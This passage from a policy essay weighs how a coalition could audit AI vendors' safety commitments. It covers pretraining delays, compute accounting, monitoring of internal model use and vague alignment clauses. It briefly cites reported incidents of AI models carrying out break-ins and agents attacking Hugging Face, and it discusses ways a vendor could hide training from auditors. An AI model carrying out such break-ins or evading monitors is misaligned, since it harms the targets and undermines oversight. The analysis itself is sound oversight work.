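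Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects.

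An outsider can confirm that the vendor announced a delay, but very little else about it. The vendor's chips may be just as busy during a delay, serving customers or running smaller experiments, so satellite images and electricity use would look much the same. Whether there was a delay also depends on what would have happened otherwise, as additionality does for renewable power. If the data or chips would not have been ready until January anyway, the vendor gave up nothing by waiting until then. Nothing suggests this happened at Anthropic, but an outsider couldn't rule it out.

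An embedded evaluator could learn much more by reading plans dated before the decision, checking the logs of jobs on the company's computers and asking the reassigned staff what they now do. These checks would establish whether the planned run had started, but ruling out a similar run under another name would be harder.

Auditors would need compute accounting to detect undisclosed uses of a vendor's chips. They would use purchase records, cloud contracts and power bills to work out how many chips the vendor controls, then multiply by the hours in the period. They would then subtract the chip-hours used for customers, research and declared training. Any remaining chip-hours were either idle or used for something the vendor didn't disclose.

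Small errors matter at this scale. Suppose a vendor has a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the auditors can account for 98 per cent of them. Over six weeks, the other 20,000 chips could perform

20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is less than a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model. If the auditors could account for only 90 per cent of the chips, the rest could perform a run of about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold.

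Cloud providers could supply part of the evidence. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, whose bills show how many it used, although both companies have invested in Anthropic. The bills don't show what the chips were doing. Even the vendor's own logs can make training look like serving customers, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers. Anthropic suggests that cryptographic proofs could help here too, presumably by confirming that chips reported as serving customers were doing so.

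Other pauses have been no easier to check. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports, on the word of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company paused its training after the Hugging Face break-in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic said a joint pause would need a credible way to show that companies had slowed.

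A verified delay might also achieve little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026), considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These views are compatible, since a delay can hurt a company's competitive position without slowing the technology much.

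A coalition would probably do better with a waiting period. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if companies did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. An auditor could check compliance from the model's completion date and the logs of who used it and for what, so this condition might count as enforceable with an audit.

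### Condition 8: monitoring unreleased models

"We monitor internal use" could mean that software reads every action a model takes, or that someone reads a few transcripts each week. The coalition should require a percentage, which an auditor can check by comparing the amount of text the vendor's servers generated for internal users with the amount the monitor read. If the servers produced 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a month and the monitor read 97 billion, the vendor has to explain the other 3 billion.

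Coverage doesn't show that the monitor works, so the contract could also set a minimum detection rate for staged attempts and a deadline for repairs. California's law requires large vendors to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and auditors could compare their findings with it.

### Conditions 9 and 10: alignment and a limit on catastrophic risk

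A clause on alignment would probably come out of negotiation looking like this:

> The Vendor shall use commercially reasonable efforts to ensure that its models are aligned with human values, and shall promptly inform Members of any material safety concern.

Any vendor with an alignment team could show "reasonable efforts". People disagree about what "human values" are, and the words "promptly" and "material" let the vendor decide what to disclose and when. A vendor with a misaligned model could comply by sending members the same documents as a vendor with an aligned one, because no test now available would settle whether a model is aligned.

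A limit on catastrophic risk has a clearer meaning, but neither a clean record nor expert opinion can show that a vendor meets it. The vendor would hire someone to produce an estimate below the limit, and coalition members would have no measurements to dispute it.

### Whether the enforceable conditions matter

A critic could fairly object that the coalition would be enforcing the least important conditions on the list, and the table largely supports this. The coalition can check publication dates and a model's identity today, but it could check only paperwork for the two conditions on which many lives might depend.

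The failures that became public in 2026 make the other conditions look less trivial. Discovering the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor chats, the break-ins by its models and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not require solving alignment. An auditor who checked filter settings, log searches and monitor coverage would have had a reasonable chance of finding each problem earlier.

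Any evidence about the hard conditions depends on some of the easy ones, because members can't use an evaluator's findings if the vendor has replaced the model or blocked publication. Pressure from buyers may also help such practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Those companies then became much more interested in the practices, and Amodei has sometimes seen customers have a similar effect.

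The critic is right that vendors may move scarce specialists to whatever the coalition checks, and that members may start to call a vendor safe because it passed. The coalition can reduce the first problem by keeping its list of conditions short. To avoid the second, it should state what passing each check establishes.

For condition 9, a buyer can draw useful evidence from outside evaluation, release records and internal monitoring (conditions 5, 6 and 8). Suppose 90 per cent of vendors with aligned models would meet all three of those conditions, and 75 per cent of vendors with misaligned models would. A buyer who started with a 50 per cent probability of misalignment would then lower it to 45 per cent if the vendor met all three, and raise it to 71 per cent if the vendor did not. Nobody has data for these percentages, and the true difference between the two groups could be smaller. The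 buyer may learn more from the evaluator's findings than from the fact that the evaluator had access, though those findings share the weaknesses of current tests.

Security, incident reports, compute limits and monitoring (conditions 2, 3, 7 and 8) are relevant to condition 10 because they can show that a vendor has made some routes to catastrophe less likely, but they reveal little about the vendor's total risk. If stolen weights accounted for a fifth of a vendor's catastrophic risk and better security halved that part, the total would fall by a tenth. A risk of 1 in 100 would become 0.9 in 100, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 would become 0.9 in 10,000. The security audit would look the same in both cases, so the coalition couldn't use it to tell which of these vendors it was buying from.
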